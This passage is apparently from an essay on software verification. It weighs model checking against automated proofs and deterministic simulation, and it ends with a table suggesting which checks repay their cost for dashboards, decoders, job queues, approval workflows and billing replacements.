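### Model checking between proofs and simulation

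Helwer estimates that model checkers such as TLC, which search a finite model state by state, used to give perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort. Helwer expects the field to split between automatically generated proofs and deterministic simulation, leaving little room for model checkers. Companies now sell a decent chance of getting such a proof, which may be incomprehensible but covers systems of any size, while deterministic simulation tests the real code.

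Engineers can still use a model to generate tests or check recorded runs, but Helwer considers both too laborious to add to most existing systems. That objection is weaker now that Specula's agents write the models and add the logging. Model checking, like proof, takes less work than it did.

The best reason to keep these tools is still that ordinary engineers understand them, well enough that some write their own model checkers for fun. This matters most when the design is wrong, because a model checker prints the steps that lead to an error such as a double charge, whereas a failed proof may mean only that the invariant is too weak. It therefore makes sense to search a small model first and attempt a proof once the search finds no errors. Helwer also expects languages such as TLA+ to remain useful to people who write specifications mainly to think through a design.

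### Which software repays which check

Some properties need almost no specification. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as never corrupting memory, from rules particular to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A programming language can enforce many of the first kind in every program written in it, as Rust does for most memory errors. These checks usually take so little effort that teams can use them even on unimportant software. Someone has to write down each rule of the second kind and keep it current, so whether it is worth checking depends much more on the software.

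Simulation and model checking are more valuable for concurrent code. SQLite is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, yet its developers never reproduced a 2010 race condition under normal conditions. Antithesis says they had to add code that forced the bug to occur before they could confirm the fix.

The table below applies these considerations to five kinds of software. The last column is a judgment, because published accounts rarely measure what a check saved.

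| Software | Cost of failure | Requirements | Concurrency | Checks most likely to repay their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dashboard | Low | Change every week | Little | Ordinary tests and agent review |
| Decoder for files from strangers | High | Stable, often a published format | Little | Fuzzing, then a proof that it never crashes, then a proof that its output is right |
| Job queue or replicated database | High | Fairly stable | A great deal | Model checking of the design and simulation of the code |
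| Approval workflow | Moderate | Change often, but are easy to state | Some | Model checking after every change |
| Replacement for an old billing system | High | Stable but unwritten | Varies | Comparison with the old system, and proofs of the few rules that people can state |

Different parts of one product can need different checks. An online shop might simulate its payment queue with thousands of new seeds every night and prove that refunds never exceed the price. Its page of recommended products needs little more than tests and a quick review, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the shop's criteria for a good one will change within a month.
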